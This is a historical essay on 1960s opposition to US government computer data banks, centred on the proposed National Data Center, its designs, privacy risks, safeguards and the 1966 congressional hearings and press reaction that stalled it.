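# Public opposition to early computing, 1965 to 1990, and what it shows about legitimacy and AI deployment

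## Computers, data banks and legitimacy in the 1960s

From about 1965 to 1990, people used hearings, campaigns and street protests to oppose large computer systems, especially those that governments ran or funded. Many of the disputes were about data banks, the period's term for computerized stores of records, usually about people. The best-known American case was the National Data Center, a federal statistics center that a committee of economists proposed in 1965 and members of Congress attacked a year later. Other disputes concerned military research on university computers and the files that Army intelligence kept on protesters. Opponents won some of these disputes outright. In others, the system went ahead with changes, or an agency or company later did the same work in another way.

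### The machines and their owners

A large computer in 1965 filled a room, needed its own staff of operators, and was usually rented by the month from its manufacturer. International Business Machines (IBM), the dominant maker, announced its System/360 family in April 1964. Salem Press' *IBM System 360 Announcement* lists monthly rents from $2,700 for a basic configuration to $115,000 for a typical large one, and purchase prices from $133,000 to $5.5 million. A year's rent on the cheapest configuration was about five times the median American family's income. The smallest main memory in the range held 8,000 characters, or about four typed pages. Despite the prices, IBM took more than 1,000 orders in the first month, and many companies bought their first computer.

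The trade magazine Computers and Automation's *Digital Computer Census* (1962) lists more than 14,000 American-made machines in use at the end of 1961, though about half were card calculators and other limited devices. By early 1963 a third of the general-purpose computers on the magazine's list were IBM 1401s, an office model that rented for about $2,500 a month. In February 1965 IBM (1965) introduced a cheaper, desk-sized model, the 1130, which rented from $695 a month and was its first computer to rent for under $1,000. The company meant it for engineers, scientists and mathematicians, who had calculations to do and few files to keep, while offices rented larger machines.

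Records usually entered these machines on punch cards, which were much older than the computer. Herman Hollerith, a census employee, devised the system for the 1890 census. Each card held one record, and the position of each hole represented a fact, such as a person's age or occupation. A sorting machine could pull out every card with a hole in a given place, so a clerk could find everyone with a given trait without reading through the rolls. Driscoll (2012), in *From Punched Cards to "Big Data"*, describes how the method spread from the census to the rest of the federal government, and to insurers, telephone companies and utilities. In its first years, the Social Security system tracked 26 million people and processed about 500,000 cards a day.

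One reel of magnetic tape, the newer medium, could hold as much as tens of thousands of cards, and an operator could copy it or mail it. Because the machine had to read a tape from one end to the other, offices kept their records in a fixed order and processed them in batches. This made record linkage, the joining of records from different sources about the same person or firm, laborious. Operators had to sort both files by a shared identifier, such as the Social Security number, and run them side by side, which worked only if the two agencies had laid out their records in compatible ways, and most had not. Yorsz (1976), in *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)*, reports that Edgar Dunn, who reviewed the data center proposal for the government's budget office, saw incompatible files as the main problem. Dunn thought that once the formats agreed, most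 files would not need to be kept in one building, because tape was compact and portable. Opponents could therefore stop a central data center from being built without preventing agencies from linking their records.

Time-sharing was the third technique that worried people, and in 1965 it was only beginning to spread beyond laboratories. It lets many users at separate terminals share one computer, which switches among their jobs so fast that each user seems to have the computer to themselves. IBM advertised a related ability of its System/360, which could receive inquiries from hundreds of remote terminals while carrying on with its main job. Paul Baran, an engineer whose work on networks influenced the design of the internet, told a House subcommittee in 1966 that large remote-access systems could endanger privacy if their owners connected them to one another.

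At these prices only organizations owned or rented computers, and the federal government was the largest single customer. U.S. Congress' *Use of Electronic Data Processing Equipment* lists 524 federal computers in June 1960 and an estimated 1,006 two years later, with the most in the Defense Department. Even so, federal agencies had only about a tenth of the country's computers in 1967, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Computers in the Federal Government*, and companies had most of the rest. Universities ran computing centers whose work included research for the military. Credit bureaus, which collect records of consumers' debts and sell them to lenders, were slower to adopt computers. According to Lauer's *Database Panic*, banks and large retailers adopted them quickly in the early 1960s, while the bureaus stayed with paper until Credit Data Corporation opened the first computerized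 bureau in Los Angeles in 1965. Its rivals then raced to computerize. The new federal data center also reached the planning stage in 1965.

### Why people were uneasy

Few Americans had ever touched a computer, but most had dealt with an office that used one or the punch-card machines that preceded it. They encountered these systems as taxpayers, draftees, debtors or prisoners. Driscoll argues that from 1890 to 1960, with few exceptions, large institutions used such systems to act upon individuals and seldom on their behalf. People received punched cards that they could not read. Driscoll also suggests that Americans associated tabulating machines with forced migration and mass murder because the Nazi and Soviet states had used them, though this is harder to document than everyday irritation with the machines.

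By the 1960s, people had already lost jobs because of government files. In *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, the media scholar Holt traces the fear of government records from the 1930s, when the new Social Security program gave each worker a number for life, through the loyalty oaths and anti-Communist investigations of the 1950s. From 1947 the government checked the names of federal employees against the files of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). An employee could be dismissed over an old membership or an informant's report, and had no right to see the file.

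In the early 1960s, new devices added to this older worry. Chief Justice Earl Warren, in a 1963 opinion in a secret-recording case, called advances in electronic communication a great danger to individual privacy. One House subcommittee investigated federal agencies' use of lie detectors on employees and applicants. Another, under Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey, examined the agencies' use of personality tests, which could ask job applicants about religion, sex and family quarrels. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Long of Missouri investigated electronic eavesdropping, especially by the government on its own staff. *Invasions of Privacy* (U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary, 1965), the part of its record on government agencies, covers eight days of hearings that July and August. None of these inquiries was about computers, but they gave members of Congress and their staff experience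 in questioning agencies about privacy, and both Long and Gallagher turned to the data center in the summer of 1966.

Books and magazines brought the subject to a wider audience. In March 1963 *Popular Science* published "Big Brother 7074 Is Watching You", which is the first entry in the notes to *Big Iron and the Small Government* (2016), a history of American data collection and privacy. The 7074 was an IBM computer that rented for about $24,000 a month. Vance Packard, a journalist already famous for a book on advertising, published *The Naked Society* in 1964. Packard treated hidden microphones, lie detectors, employment screening and credit investigation as one trend, which helped readers see a government computer file as part of it.

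Alan Westin, a political scientist and lawyer at Columbia University, defined privacy in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) as people's claim to decide what others may learn about them, when, how and to what extent. On this view the harm lies in the loss of control, so transferring a record can be wrong even if the record is accurate and was collected lawfully. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness, for example, has not agreed to let an employer know. The definition suited data banks well, since they were meant to combine facts that people had given to different offices for different reasons. Westin's book came out a year after the first hearings on the data center, so it can explain how the argument developed but not how it began. Arthur Miller's *The Assault on Privacy*, another influential work on the subject, followed in 1971.

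The Vietnam War gave a younger group its own reasons for distrust. The draft depended on records, and Driscoll reads the burning of draft cards as a symbolic attack on the state's information systems. At many universities, demonstrators gathered outside the computing centers to disrupt military research. They opposed the war and had little in common with the lawyers and legislators who worried about dossiers, files that combine what different organizations know about one person. The two groups came to share an opponent when the Army's files on protesters became public.

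Most of the evidence for this unease consists of books, hearings and magazine articles. These show clearly what writers and legislators thought, but it is much less certain how far the wider public agreed with them before 1966.

### Legitimacy, legality and popularity

Legitimacy is the general belief that an institution or system has the right to do what it does. The standard account in the study of organizations, the sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), defines it as "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of its society, and divides it into three kinds according to what the belief is based on.

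Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest, as when a shopper accepts a credit bureau's data bank because it makes loans quicker to get. Moral legitimacy comes from a judgment that the activity is right, so a citizen who has never needed a cancer registry may approve of it because it serves medical research. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity, when people understand something and take it for granted. The Social Security file caused alarm in the 1930s, but thirty years later few workers thought about it.

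How familiar a new thing seems depends a good deal on the category people put it in, and in 1966 there was no settled idea of what a data bank was. Yorsz compares the role that the economists wanted for the National Data Center to that of the Library of Congress, while Gallagher spoke of dossiers. The same reels of tape seem harmless when described as a library and sinister when described as dossiers.

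Suchman later helped revise the account in *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that defines legitimacy by perceived appropriateness. It leaves out "desirable", a word that had led researchers to confuse legitimacy with status and reputation. The review also describes four conditions an organization can be in. An organization is accepted when nobody thinks to question it, proper when someone has examined it and approved, debated when people actively disagree about it, and illegitimate when the broad view is that it should change radically or cease to exist. The review rates "proper" as less secure than "accepted", because whoever examined the organization once may do so again, and it rates "debated" as unstable. These conditions fit data banks well. A hearing can start an open debate about a system that nobody had noticed, and the system does not go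 back to being unnoticed if it is then approved.

Deephouse and colleagues list conformity with rules as only one of four criteria by which people judge legitimacy, alongside pragmatic, moral and cognitive criteria. Before the Privacy Act of 1974, no general federal statute governed the files that agencies kept on individuals, so an agency could legally build a data bank that many people thought it should not build. A legislature can also authorize a system without easing the public's doubts about it.

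Legitimacy also differs from popularity, and the review classes favorability under reputation. Hardly anyone likes the tax office, yet most people accept that it has a right to hold their returns. Customers may love a department store but would be angry to learn what information its credit department keeps on them.

The review also uses a distinction from earlier work between performance challenges, which are complaints that an organization does its job badly, and value challenges, which are complaints that it should not be doing that job. A critic who finds wrong entries or loose security in a data bank makes a performance challenge, which the organization can answer with better clerks and better security. A critic who objects to anyone gathering those records in one place makes a value challenge, and perfectly accurate records would only strengthen that objection. Much of the argument over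 data banks went wrong because officials answered value challenges with promises of good management.

Suchman's concept of legitimacy is limited because it describes what people believe about an institution's rights, and those beliefs can be mistaken. A system may be fully legitimate in this sense because hardly anyone knows what it does.

### Five outcomes and the durable constraint

Five things could happen to a computer system that lost legitimacy. Suppose a state plans to combine its welfare, tax and police records in one computer file, under each resident's name, and residents object.

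| Outcome | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | The sponsor gives up the project and nobody takes it over | The state leaves the records in separate offices |
| Relocated | The project continues at another site, under another owner or under another name | A private contractor builds the joint file and sells the state access |
| Reshaped | The project goes ahead with a different design or a narrower purpose | The state leaves out police records and removes the names |
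| Regulated | The project goes ahead much as planned, under enforceable rules | Residents gain the right to see and correct their entries |
| Replaced | The project ends, and a different system does the same job | Welfare and tax offices keep their own files and compare tapes every month |

A contested project can be relocated, keeping its staff, equipment or funds, or it can end and have its function taken over by a replacement. The two are easy to confuse. Opponents usually notice a relocation because they can trace what moved. A replacement is easier to miss because it may come years later, as routine administration, from an office that took no part in the original dispute.

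The outcomes can also combine, and how a case is classified can change over time. A legislature may strip a project of its worst features and regulate the rest. A file that counts as stopped after one year may count as replaced after ten. Sponsors also abandoned computer projects because they cost too much or did not work, and protests under way at the time can be wrongly credited with stopping them.

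A durable constraint is a limit on how a technology may be used that still binds ten years later, after public attention has moved on. Ten years is a convention, which allows time for reporters to find other subjects, committees to gain new members and the machines to change. The limit has to fall on use, so a duty to publish a notice about a data bank does not count if the agency may then do as it likes with the records. The limit also has to hold when someone wants to cross it. A rule against linking two files does not constrain an agency until the agency has a reason to link them, such as a budget crisis or a crime wave.

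## What the National Data Center would have done

The economists behind the National Data Center complained that the federal government collected a great deal of information about American households and firms at public expense, but researchers could use little of it. In 1959 the executive committee of the American Economic Association asked the Social Science Research Council, a private body that organizes studies across the social sciences, to look into the problem. The council gave the job to a committee of six under Richard Ruggles, an economist at Yale. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus 2013), a history written at the Census Bureau, follows the idea from that committee through two further designs, each more ambitious than the last.

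### What researchers could not find out

The Ruggles committee met with agencies in six departments between 1962 and 1964 and reported in April 1965. It inventoried 20 agencies, which held more than 600 major sets of data on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 reels of tape. At 50,000 cards to a reel, all the cards would have fitted on 2,000 more reels, so bulk was a minor obstacle. A larger one was that researchers often did not know what data existed. In *The Federal Data Center*, a summary prepared for Congress at the Library of Congress, Chartrand (1968) adds that agencies indexed and stored their files in different ways, had different rules about who could use them, and kept too little documentation for outsiders to process them.

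A researcher outside the government usually had to ask an agency for a special tabulation. The agency's staff ran the tapes and handed over a table, and the researcher never saw the records behind it. A researcher who then had a new question paid for another table. By 1964 the economists who advised the Census Bureau were complaining that university researchers often could not afford these tabulations.

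Some questions could be answered only by matching individual people's records across agencies. If officials wanted to know whether a job-training course raised the wages of people on welfare, the welfare office had records of who took the course, the tax office had their earnings, and the Census Bureau had data on their schooling and families. Accurate tables from each agency would not show whether the course worked. A comparison of counties might show wages rising faster where more people trained, but the raises could have gone to people who never took the course. Officials would need to find the trainees' own tax records. Questions like this became more pressing in the mid-1960s, when President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programs put new federal money into schools, housing, health and antipoverty work.

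### Three designs

Ruggles and colleagues recommended that the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, immediately set up a federal data center that would work much like a library. The center would have authority to obtain other agencies' tapes soon after those agencies had cleaned and edited them. Its staff would know the subject matter well enough to advise users, and scholars would pay the cost of the results they ordered. Agencies had promised confidentiality to many of the people and firms that supplied the data, but the committee argued that the center could supply totals and averages, or disguise records so that nobody could trace them to a respondent. As proof, it cited a Census Bureau sample of 100,000 households from which the bureau had removed detailed geography. Few people have probably read the original report, since FreeGovInfo's *Ruggles report on preservation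 and use of economic data liberated!* found that only three American libraries held it before the site's volunteer scanned it.

The Budget Bureau then hired Edgar Dunn, a former Commerce Department official, who worked from June to November 1965 and shifted the plan's emphasis from storing tapes to matching the incompatible files: "Record association is the paramount need." Hoffman (1969), a survey of computers and privacy by the computer scientist Lance Hoffman, reproduced Dunn's diagnosis. Many useful records were by-products of regulation, made by agencies with no equipment for serving researchers. No reference work told users whether two files were compatible. Agencies had collected and coded data in ways that once made sense but now made files hard to match, and some subjects had no records at all.

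Dunn's center would therefore have been a service bureau as well as an archive. It would have managed the files, directed users to the right ones, and processed data on request, including matching records from different agencies. Dunn proposed a quick start using about 9,000 tapes identified in a study by Rudolph Mendelsohn, which the agencies could bring together for roughly $260,000, or about ten weeks' rent on a typical large System/360. Chartrand lists the main holdings as 5,300 reels from the Internal Revenue Service, 1,900 of Social Security data, 1,125 of census housing and population data, and a few dozen on wages and family spending. Tax and Social Security records would have filled four-fifths of the reels. Dunn presented this as a convenient beginning, but it would have put the government's most sensitive financial records into the collection first.

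In December 1965 Johnson announced a task force under Carl Kaysen, head of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Ruggles was a member, along with four other academics, Kaysen included, and a man from a commercial statistics company. Their report came out in October 1966, three months after a House subcommittee had held hostile hearings on the idea. By then the plan had grown into a reorganization of federal statistics. A new Director of the Federal Statistical System, in the Executive Office of the President, would oversee the data center, the Census Bureau and the Budget Bureau's own statistics office. The center would have eight functions:

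1. Keep an inventory of all available government data.
2. Set and enforce uniform standards on disclosure.
3. Do similar work for data from state and local governments.
4. Assemble and integrate federal data, and preserve them in usable form.
5. Set standards for future collection, so that administrative records could serve as statistics and different bodies of data could link to one another.
6. Give researchers a place to work with the data.
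7. Develop the machines and programs for the job.
8. Write the rules and fees for researchers outside the government.

The task force placed the director so high because agencies were slow to cooperate. Its members blamed this on jealousy and rivalry between agencies, and on the low priority that the Census Bureau and others gave to joint work. The reluctance also protected people, because it kept the agencies' files separate. Kaysen's group wanted the center to combine the files as far as feasible and keep as much of the original information as possible, so the center would have needed detailed records as well as summaries.

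### Why a statistical center needs names

All three groups said that the center would publish only statistics, or records that nobody could trace. Linking one person's records still requires something that identifies the person. With the job-training example and the equipment of 1966, the work would go like this:

1. Operators choose an identifier that both files contain. The tax and Social Security files shared the Social Security number. The census did not ask for that number, so its records would need a match on name, address and age, which goes wrong when people move, marry or share a common name.
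2. They sort the tapes and run them side by side. Wherever the same number appears on both, the computer writes a longer record to a third tape, with the course and the wages together.
3. A program ignores the names and numbers on the third tape and calculates average wages for people who took the course and people who did not.

The published table contains no names, and the staff could erase the identifying numbers after a single study. A permanent center could not do that so easily, because next year's wages would arrive on a new tape and the staff would need the numbers again to match the wages to the right people. They could replace the numbers with codes, but then someone would have to keep the list that pairs codes with numbers.

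Paul Baran made much the same point to Gallagher's subcommittee in July 1966, in testimony that *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020) reprints at length. Frank Horton, a New York congressman, asked whether engineers could design a system that would provide only statistics. Baran replied that perhaps they could, if its users knew every question they would ever want to ask. Otherwise, he said, the center would have to keep the information "in raw form". A research archive is meant to answer questions that nobody has thought of yet, so the center would inevitably have had to keep raw data.

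A center could reduce the exposure by linking only a sample. If it linked one person in a thousand, the other 999 would have no joint record to misuse. Budget Bureau officials later relied on this idea, and in May 1968, according to the newspaper report *Americans on File*, they insisted they would work with summaries and samples and leave individual case files alone. Dunn's matching service would still have needed individual records for everyone in the sample, and the 1965 plan to collect tax and Social Security tapes did not depend on sampling.

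### Testing the fear of dossiers

Critics said that the center would produce dossiers, and its sponsors replied that they had no interest in individuals. Part of this dispute can be tested with arithmetic. The United States had about 200 million people. A yes-or-no fact that is true of half the population, such as whether a person was born in the first half of the year, would narrow the possible people to 100 million. If the facts were unrelated to each other, ten would narrow them to about 195,000, and twenty to about 190. Twenty-eight such facts have 268 million possible combinations, which is more than the number of Americans, but some people would share a combination by chance and just under half would be unique. With 35 facts, more than 99 percent would be.

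Real records hold facts that narrow the possibilities much faster. If birthdays are spread over seventy years, about 3,900 people in the whole country share a given date of birth and sex. Adding one of the roughly 3,000 counties leaves little more than one person on average. A record without a name can therefore still identify someone to a reader who knows when and where that person was born. The Ruggles committee had good reason to cite a sample without detailed geography, because leaving out the place protected the households more than leaving out the names did. But researchers who study local labor markets or schools need to know the place.

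A data bank that releases only counts can still reveal facts about individuals. Suppose a county has 40 dentists, and only one of them is 45 and has four children. A neighbor asks how many dentists in the county fit that description, and the answer is one. The neighbor then asks how many of those have had psychiatric treatment, and the answer is one if the dentist has and zero if not. Further questions can reveal the dentist's income, debts or criminal record. In a trade magazine in May 1970, Hoffman and another computer scientist, W. F. Miller, described this way of extracting a dossier from a statistical data bank and some ways to prevent it.

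The obvious remedy is to refuse any answer smaller than, say, five. Two permitted questions can get around it:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many dentists in the county have had psychiatric treatment? | 6 |
| How many have, leaving out any who are 45 with four children? | 5 |

The difference is the dentist. Neither answer reveals anything alone, so a rule that looks at one question at a time will miss it.

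In 1966 this would have been a clumsy way to spy on a neighbor. Each question would have required a separate computer run, which cost money, and the center's staff would have seen the requests. The person asking would also have had to know that the dentist was in the file. Time-sharing would remove most of these obstacles, because a user at a terminal could ask hundreds of questions in an afternoon without going through a clerk.

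Someone inside the center would not have needed the trick. According to Chartrand, people in the debate said several times that to "break" the center an intruder would need a machine, a code book, a set of instructions and a technician. The center itself would have had all four. Once its staff had linked the files, a program that averaged the wages of 10,000 trainees could, with a small change, print everything on the tape about one of them. Sponsors could truthfully say that they planned no dossiers, but the machine would still have been able to make them. *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022) quotes Vance Packard's warning to the subcommittee about the power of "the people in a position to push computer buttons".

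### Baran's safeguards

Baran thought that engineers could make misuse difficult and wanted the computer industry to start before the government forced it to. In his testimony, he proposed simple encryption on communication lines, just strong enough to make eavesdropping more trouble than it was worth, and light scrambling of stored files so that a thief could not read them immediately. Outside auditors would check programs at random for a "secret door" left by a programmer and report suspected misuse to the authorities. The system would record the source of each request and alert an operator when one file drew too many inquiries or one source made an unusual number across files. Owners of separate systems would agree on rules for inquiries between them before connecting them.

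The record of requests could have helped in the dentist's case, because a clerk who saw both questions together might notice that one answer could be subtracted from the other. Other measures targeted wiretappers, thieves and dishonest programmers, and would have done little against a director who had legal authority over the files and decided to use them differently.

Asked whether a design could be foolproof, Baran called that "a rough word" and said that nobody had yet examined the safeguards in enough detail to know how well they would work. Horton concluded that Congress lacked the technical information to protect individuals by law, and Baran agreed. In *Remarks on the Question of Privacy* (1967), a paper on mental health records, Baran predicted that shared computer files would not at first have safeguards to match the sensitivity of their contents.

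Baran's employer, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force, soon produced a fuller list of safeguards. In *System Implications of Information Privacy*, Petersen and Turn (1967) added passwords that work only once, shielding against radio emissions, and regular checks on machines, programs and staff, though they still considered hardware breakdowns an unsolved problem. They also concluded that designers could probably make the cost of protection proportional to the amount wanted. The protection of the people in the files would therefore have depended on how much the center's managers chose to spend.

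### The case for the center

The sponsors had a stronger case than most of their critics allowed. They mainly argued that the government was spending heavily on programs whose effects it could not measure. In 1967 the Joint Economic Committee, the only part of Congress to support the center, called existing statistics "totally inadequate" for policy needs. It expected better data on productivity, prices and income to improve economic policy and the design of government programs. Linked records could show that a training course did nothing for its students, and the money could then go elsewhere. Outside scholars with access to the records could also check what a program's managers said about it.

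The center would also have reduced repeated paperwork for nearly everyone, since agencies often asked the same people and firms for the same facts. A small business that had reported its payroll to the tax office would not have had to report it again to a statistical agency. Charles Schultze, the budget director, told Johnson in November 1965 that the government should use its administrative records wherever possible before sending out more forms. Kaysen's group also expected the center to cut processing and storage costs.

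The sponsors could argue that the existing arrangement protected privacy less well than it appeared to. Each agency had its own rules, and some were weak. A Senate survey of federal files, begun in 1966, found that some confidentiality provisions meant little or went unenforced. One center with a single standard, trained staff and a duty to check results before release could have protected people better than twenty offices with different standards. The center would also have had no power to tax anyone or cut off a benefit, and Raymond Bowman, who ran statistical policy at the Budget Bureau, did not want it to collect data directly from the public.

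The strength of this argument depends on the danger. Common rules and expert staff are a real improvement against a careless clerk or a badly designed table, but separate and incompatible files protect better against a future government that wants to find people. An official would have to approach each agency and then match the records, and the sponsors wanted to remove that tedious work. A center that linked only samples and erased the identifiers after each study would have kept much of the benefit with less of the danger, though it would have ruled out some research questions.

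### What the plans provided for confidentiality

The designers considered confidentiality, mostly as a question of what data the center would release. Dunn expected the center to process data into a form that disclosed nothing about individuals, so that sensitive records would stay inside. Specialists from the National Bureau of Standards, who wrote a technical appendix to Dunn's report, wanted staff to audit material before release. They admitted that this raised difficult issues requiring intensive study, and trusted mathematics and computer science to resolve them. Kaysen's group agreed unanimously that nobody should use the statistical system in a way that violated an individual's right to privacy, and made the center responsible for setting disclosure standards.

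None of the eight functions in Kaysen's report limited the kinds of records that the center could take in. The task force wanted all the large bodies of demographic, economic and social data that federal agencies produced, with similar work on state and local data to follow. The functions also gave people no way to see or correct what the center held on them. The sponsors probably saw no need for this, since they did not intend to make decisions about individuals. A wrong entry would have little effect on an average, but it would matter a good deal if someone later used the file to check a claim for benefits.

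The most contentious omission in Dunn's plan concerned promises that agencies had already made. They had collected many of their records under laws or pledges that restricted disclosure. Dunn proposed that Congress pass a law relieving them of some of those restrictions when they sent files to the center, which would take over their duty to protect the data. This was a neat legal solution, but by Westin's definition of privacy it was itself an injury, since the plan offered no way to ask the households that had answered the Census Bureau for their consent. In 1957 Robert Burgess, then director of the Census Bureau, had argued that researchers also had a selfish reason to care about confidentiality. If looser disclosure rules made the statistics worse, he wrote, researchers would suffer more than anyone, and many of them had urged the bureau to protect what people told it in confidence.

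## How the National Data Center was stopped

Dunn wrote his report for people who already worked in federal statistics. Congress first took evidence on it in June 1966, when Edward Long's Senate subcommittee held five days of hearings on electronic eavesdropping. Dunn was the only witness on the data center. He testified for a few hours, mostly about the center's public benefits, and according to Kraus played down the privacy question. On June 16, the last day of the hearings, he wrote to Kaysen and to Charles Zwick, an assistant director of the Budget Bureau, about the "flap" over personal privacy, and admitted he did not have "the foggiest idea what kicked it off."

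People were already describing the National Data Center as a dossier system a month before the House hearings that made the charge famous, and this early criticism helped stop the center. Chartrand's reading list on the center includes a Senate speech that Long gave on May 9, titled "The Ultimate Big Brother", and House remarks by Frank Horton on June 14. On June 24 Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, asserted in the Los Angeles Times that the center would give the White House the power of a police state.

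Unfortunately for its supporters, the proposal also reached committees that were looking for invasions of privacy. Sam Ervin of North Carolina, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on constitutional rights, had worked on the privacy of government employees for at least eight years, and Cornelius Gallagher's House subcommittee had just finished examining personality tests. If the plan had gone first to the Joint Economic Committee, the committee would probably have asked about the quality of wage and price statistics. It asked about them in 1967 and endorsed a center, but by then Congress had been arguing about dossiers for a year.

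### Three days in July

Yorsz judges that none of the three members of Gallagher's subcommittee was well disposed toward the center. When Gallagher opened the hearings on July 26, he said that the aim was "a climate of concern" that would lead to guidelines while leaving room for research and efficient government. He also called the thought of federal records "neatly bundled together into one compact package" appalling. The order of witnesses helped the critics, because Vance Packard and Charles Reich, a Yale law professor, spoke on the first day, and Bowman, Ruggles and Dunn had to spend the second day responding to other people's descriptions of their plan. On the third day the subcommittee heard two computer specialists, Paul Baran and Burton Squires of the University of Illinois, and the director of New York State's Identification and Intelligence System.

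Packard described the trail of records everyone leaves: birth certificates, tax returns, school grades, IQ scores, driving offenses, hospital files, and moving companies' inventories of people's possessions. The sponsors had not asked for most of these records, but they could not point to any limit in their reports.

Reich worried about what happens to an opinion once it enters a permanent file. A professor's unfavorable letter about a student normally reaches one employer, who can telephone the professor and ask what it meant. In a central file, the letter would still be there ten years later, readers would trust it because it came from a computer, and the student might never get the chance to answer it. Similarly, a driver with two or three speeding tickets might appear to have a criminal record.

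These arguments apply only to files that officials use to make decisions about people, so the critics needed a reason to expect the government to use the center that way. John Macy, the chairman of the Civil Service Commission, had just given them one in the Saturday Review of July 23, where he praised the commission's computers for scheduling and grading examinations, mailing out the results, and searching personnel records for the best candidate for a job. Packard, Reich and the members had all read the article and brought it up at the hearings.

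Bowman came badly prepared. He did not know Dunn's cost estimates well and seemed unaware of the 9,000 tapes Dunn wanted to start with. He said the center would hold no intelligence records, but he could not explain to the members' satisfaction how those differed from statistical records, and he gave no example of a file the center would leave out. Gallagher asked why neither report had discussed privacy. Bowman answered that everyone working on the plan had assumed it went without saying: "it didn't get mentioned. I am very sorry."

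Dunn also had to explain a more awkward passage. His report had recommended assembling the 9,000 tapes quickly and had observed that the Budget Bureau could probably pay for this out of contingency funds, which would not require asking Congress. Dunn told the members that the center would only keep the tapes safe until someone could judge their value, because the agencies might otherwise destroy them. The report had not made this clear, and the members continued to treat the tapes as the start of something much larger.

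The sponsors believed that members of Congress had confused different kinds of records. Statisticians distinguished between administrative records, such as license applications; intelligence records, such as police files; and statistical records, which were used only for counting. By long custom they kept the three apart, and Yorsz thinks that the sponsors' failure to explain this contributed enormously to the criticism. But the separation was only a custom, and Yorsz adds that the sponsors had not considered whether it would survive in a new institution built to combine files. They were thinking of the Census Bureau, which had an excellent record on disclosure, while Congress also had to consider the tax service, whose record Yorsz calls abysmal.

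In August, Gallagher acknowledged to the House that the Budget Bureau did not intend to build dossiers, but said "our concern is what an innocent statistical center could turn into" as pressure grew to add more data. The hearings did little to test this prediction. The members asked no witness from outside the executive branch what good the center might do.

### What the newspapers repeated

Editorials followed within days. On July 29 the Christian Science Monitor called the plan a monstrous invasion of privacy in an editorial headed "Tyranny of the Statistic". The Wall Street Journal had published the only article in favor of the center that Yorsz found in the press, but on August 5 its editors asked Congress to get rid of "the Budget Bureau's incipient octopus." The New York Times warned of an "Orwellian nightmare" on August 9. The Paterson Evening News in New Jersey used the headline "A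 Giant Peeping Tom", and Time reported that Gallagher and some others saw the center as a "computerized fact vampire".

Several of these writers described a center that nobody had proposed. On July 31 the Winston-Salem Journal and Sentinel reported that the computer would ultimately hold every citizen's life history, including school grades, personality traits, police record and credit rating. Packard had given a similar list five days earlier to describe records that already existed in scattered offices, and the newspaper turned it into a forecast of the center's contents. In October Gallagher put a collection of such articles into the Congressional Record, in an eighteen-page entry, as a sign of public concern about a danger that his own hearings had publicized.

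Readers picked up the vocabulary. In January 1967 a nun in Rogers City, Michigan, wrote to her congressman about the "Computer dossier data bank". Other people wrote to the budget director and the president. Gallagher's congressional papers include a folder on the center, filed under *Privacy*, in which most of the correspondence concerns constituents' opposition. The letters are good evidence that the opposition went beyond Washington, but it is hard to estimate from them how many people shared it, because people who write to a congressman about a statistical agency are not a fair sample of the country.

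### Why so mixed a coalition mattered

The opponents disagreed about much else. The Wall Street Journal worried about agencies that harassed businesses, and The New York Times about the FBI's interest in what people read and which organizations they joined. The Daughters of the American Revolution, a conservative society for women descended from supporters of the Revolution, resolved in 1967 that a complete dossier could be used for blackmail. A writer in the Chicago Sentinel imagined officials pushing a button to get a list of all Zionists, integrationists, pacifists, Seventh-day Adventists or Roman Catholics. Rabbi Norman Lamm found no technical objection to the plan in Jewish law, but thought that the spirit of the law and universal morality required rejecting it.

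Democratic chairmen led the attack in Congress, even though their target was a Democratic president's budget office. Republicans joined them, including Jackson Betts of Ohio, who argued that legal safeguards would not ultimately stop an overzealous bureaucrat or an autocratic government from using the center against its critics.

This mixture of opponents made it hard for the sponsors to strike a bargain. A promise to keep out FBI files might have satisfied civil libertarians, but it would not have reassured a company worried about its tax returns. Leaving out the tax returns would have removed more than half of Dunn's first 9,000 tapes. The opponents could disagree about remedies as long as they agreed that the government should not build the center, and each group could imagine its own enemy running it. Members of Congress could also oppose the plan safely, because no voter yet depended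 on the center for a job or benefit.

A few economists and statisticians were on the other side, but they were divided. The American Statistical Association told the budget director in 1967 that it supported the proposal in principle, but that Kaysen's recommendations went "too far, too fast." A former government statistician faulted Kaysen's group for not working out the details of confidentiality. Canon Michael Hamilton gave perhaps the most balanced view in a September 1966 sermon at Washington Cathedral. He warned that a tyrant could dismantle any safeguard, but still concluded that the country should go on cautiously with its plans.

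### Three billion records

While Gallagher's subcommittee debated the proposed center, Long's subcommittee asked federal agencies what records they already held on individuals. It published the results in 1967 as *Government Dossier*. The agencies had more than three billion records, about fifteen for every American, including names and addresses, criminal histories, mental health records and financial records. The subcommittee considered much of the information irrelevant.

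*How "Archive" Became a Verb* (Acker, 2025) describes how concern then shifted from what computers could do to how much agencies had collected. This hurt the sponsors, because three billion records sounded far more alarming than 9,000 tapes. But the survey also showed a weakness in the case against the center, because stopping it would not stop agencies from exchanging the records they already had. A writer in Look magazine argued in June 1968 that agencies could already match one another's data and so had a data center in practice, whether or not anyone officially set one up.

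Arthur Miller, a law professor who had been one of the center's sternest critics, came to a similar conclusion in 1971, calling the apparent victory over the center "largely a Pyrrhic one", partly because industry was computerizing its records too. Acker goes further and argues that the government could not have overseen its files properly without first centralizing them. That seems too strong, since inspectors can check the records of twenty agencies without merging them, although Congress had not created any such inspectors.

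### Concessions and delay

The Budget Bureau began to make concessions in the winter after the hearings. Kaysen's report of October 1966 had a short appendix on privacy that left it to Congress to set a general standard for disclosure. Kaysen told Zwick that he had "kind of got mad at Gallagher" and that the appendix might need toning down. Gallagher wrote to Charles Schultze, the budget director, that the report was superficial and a rehash of the earlier studies. In February 1967 Schultze met Gallagher and agreed that the center, if Congress approved it, would hold only statistical summaries and sample data. In March Gallagher announced that Schultze had promised to take no further action until the bureau had fully studied the consequences.

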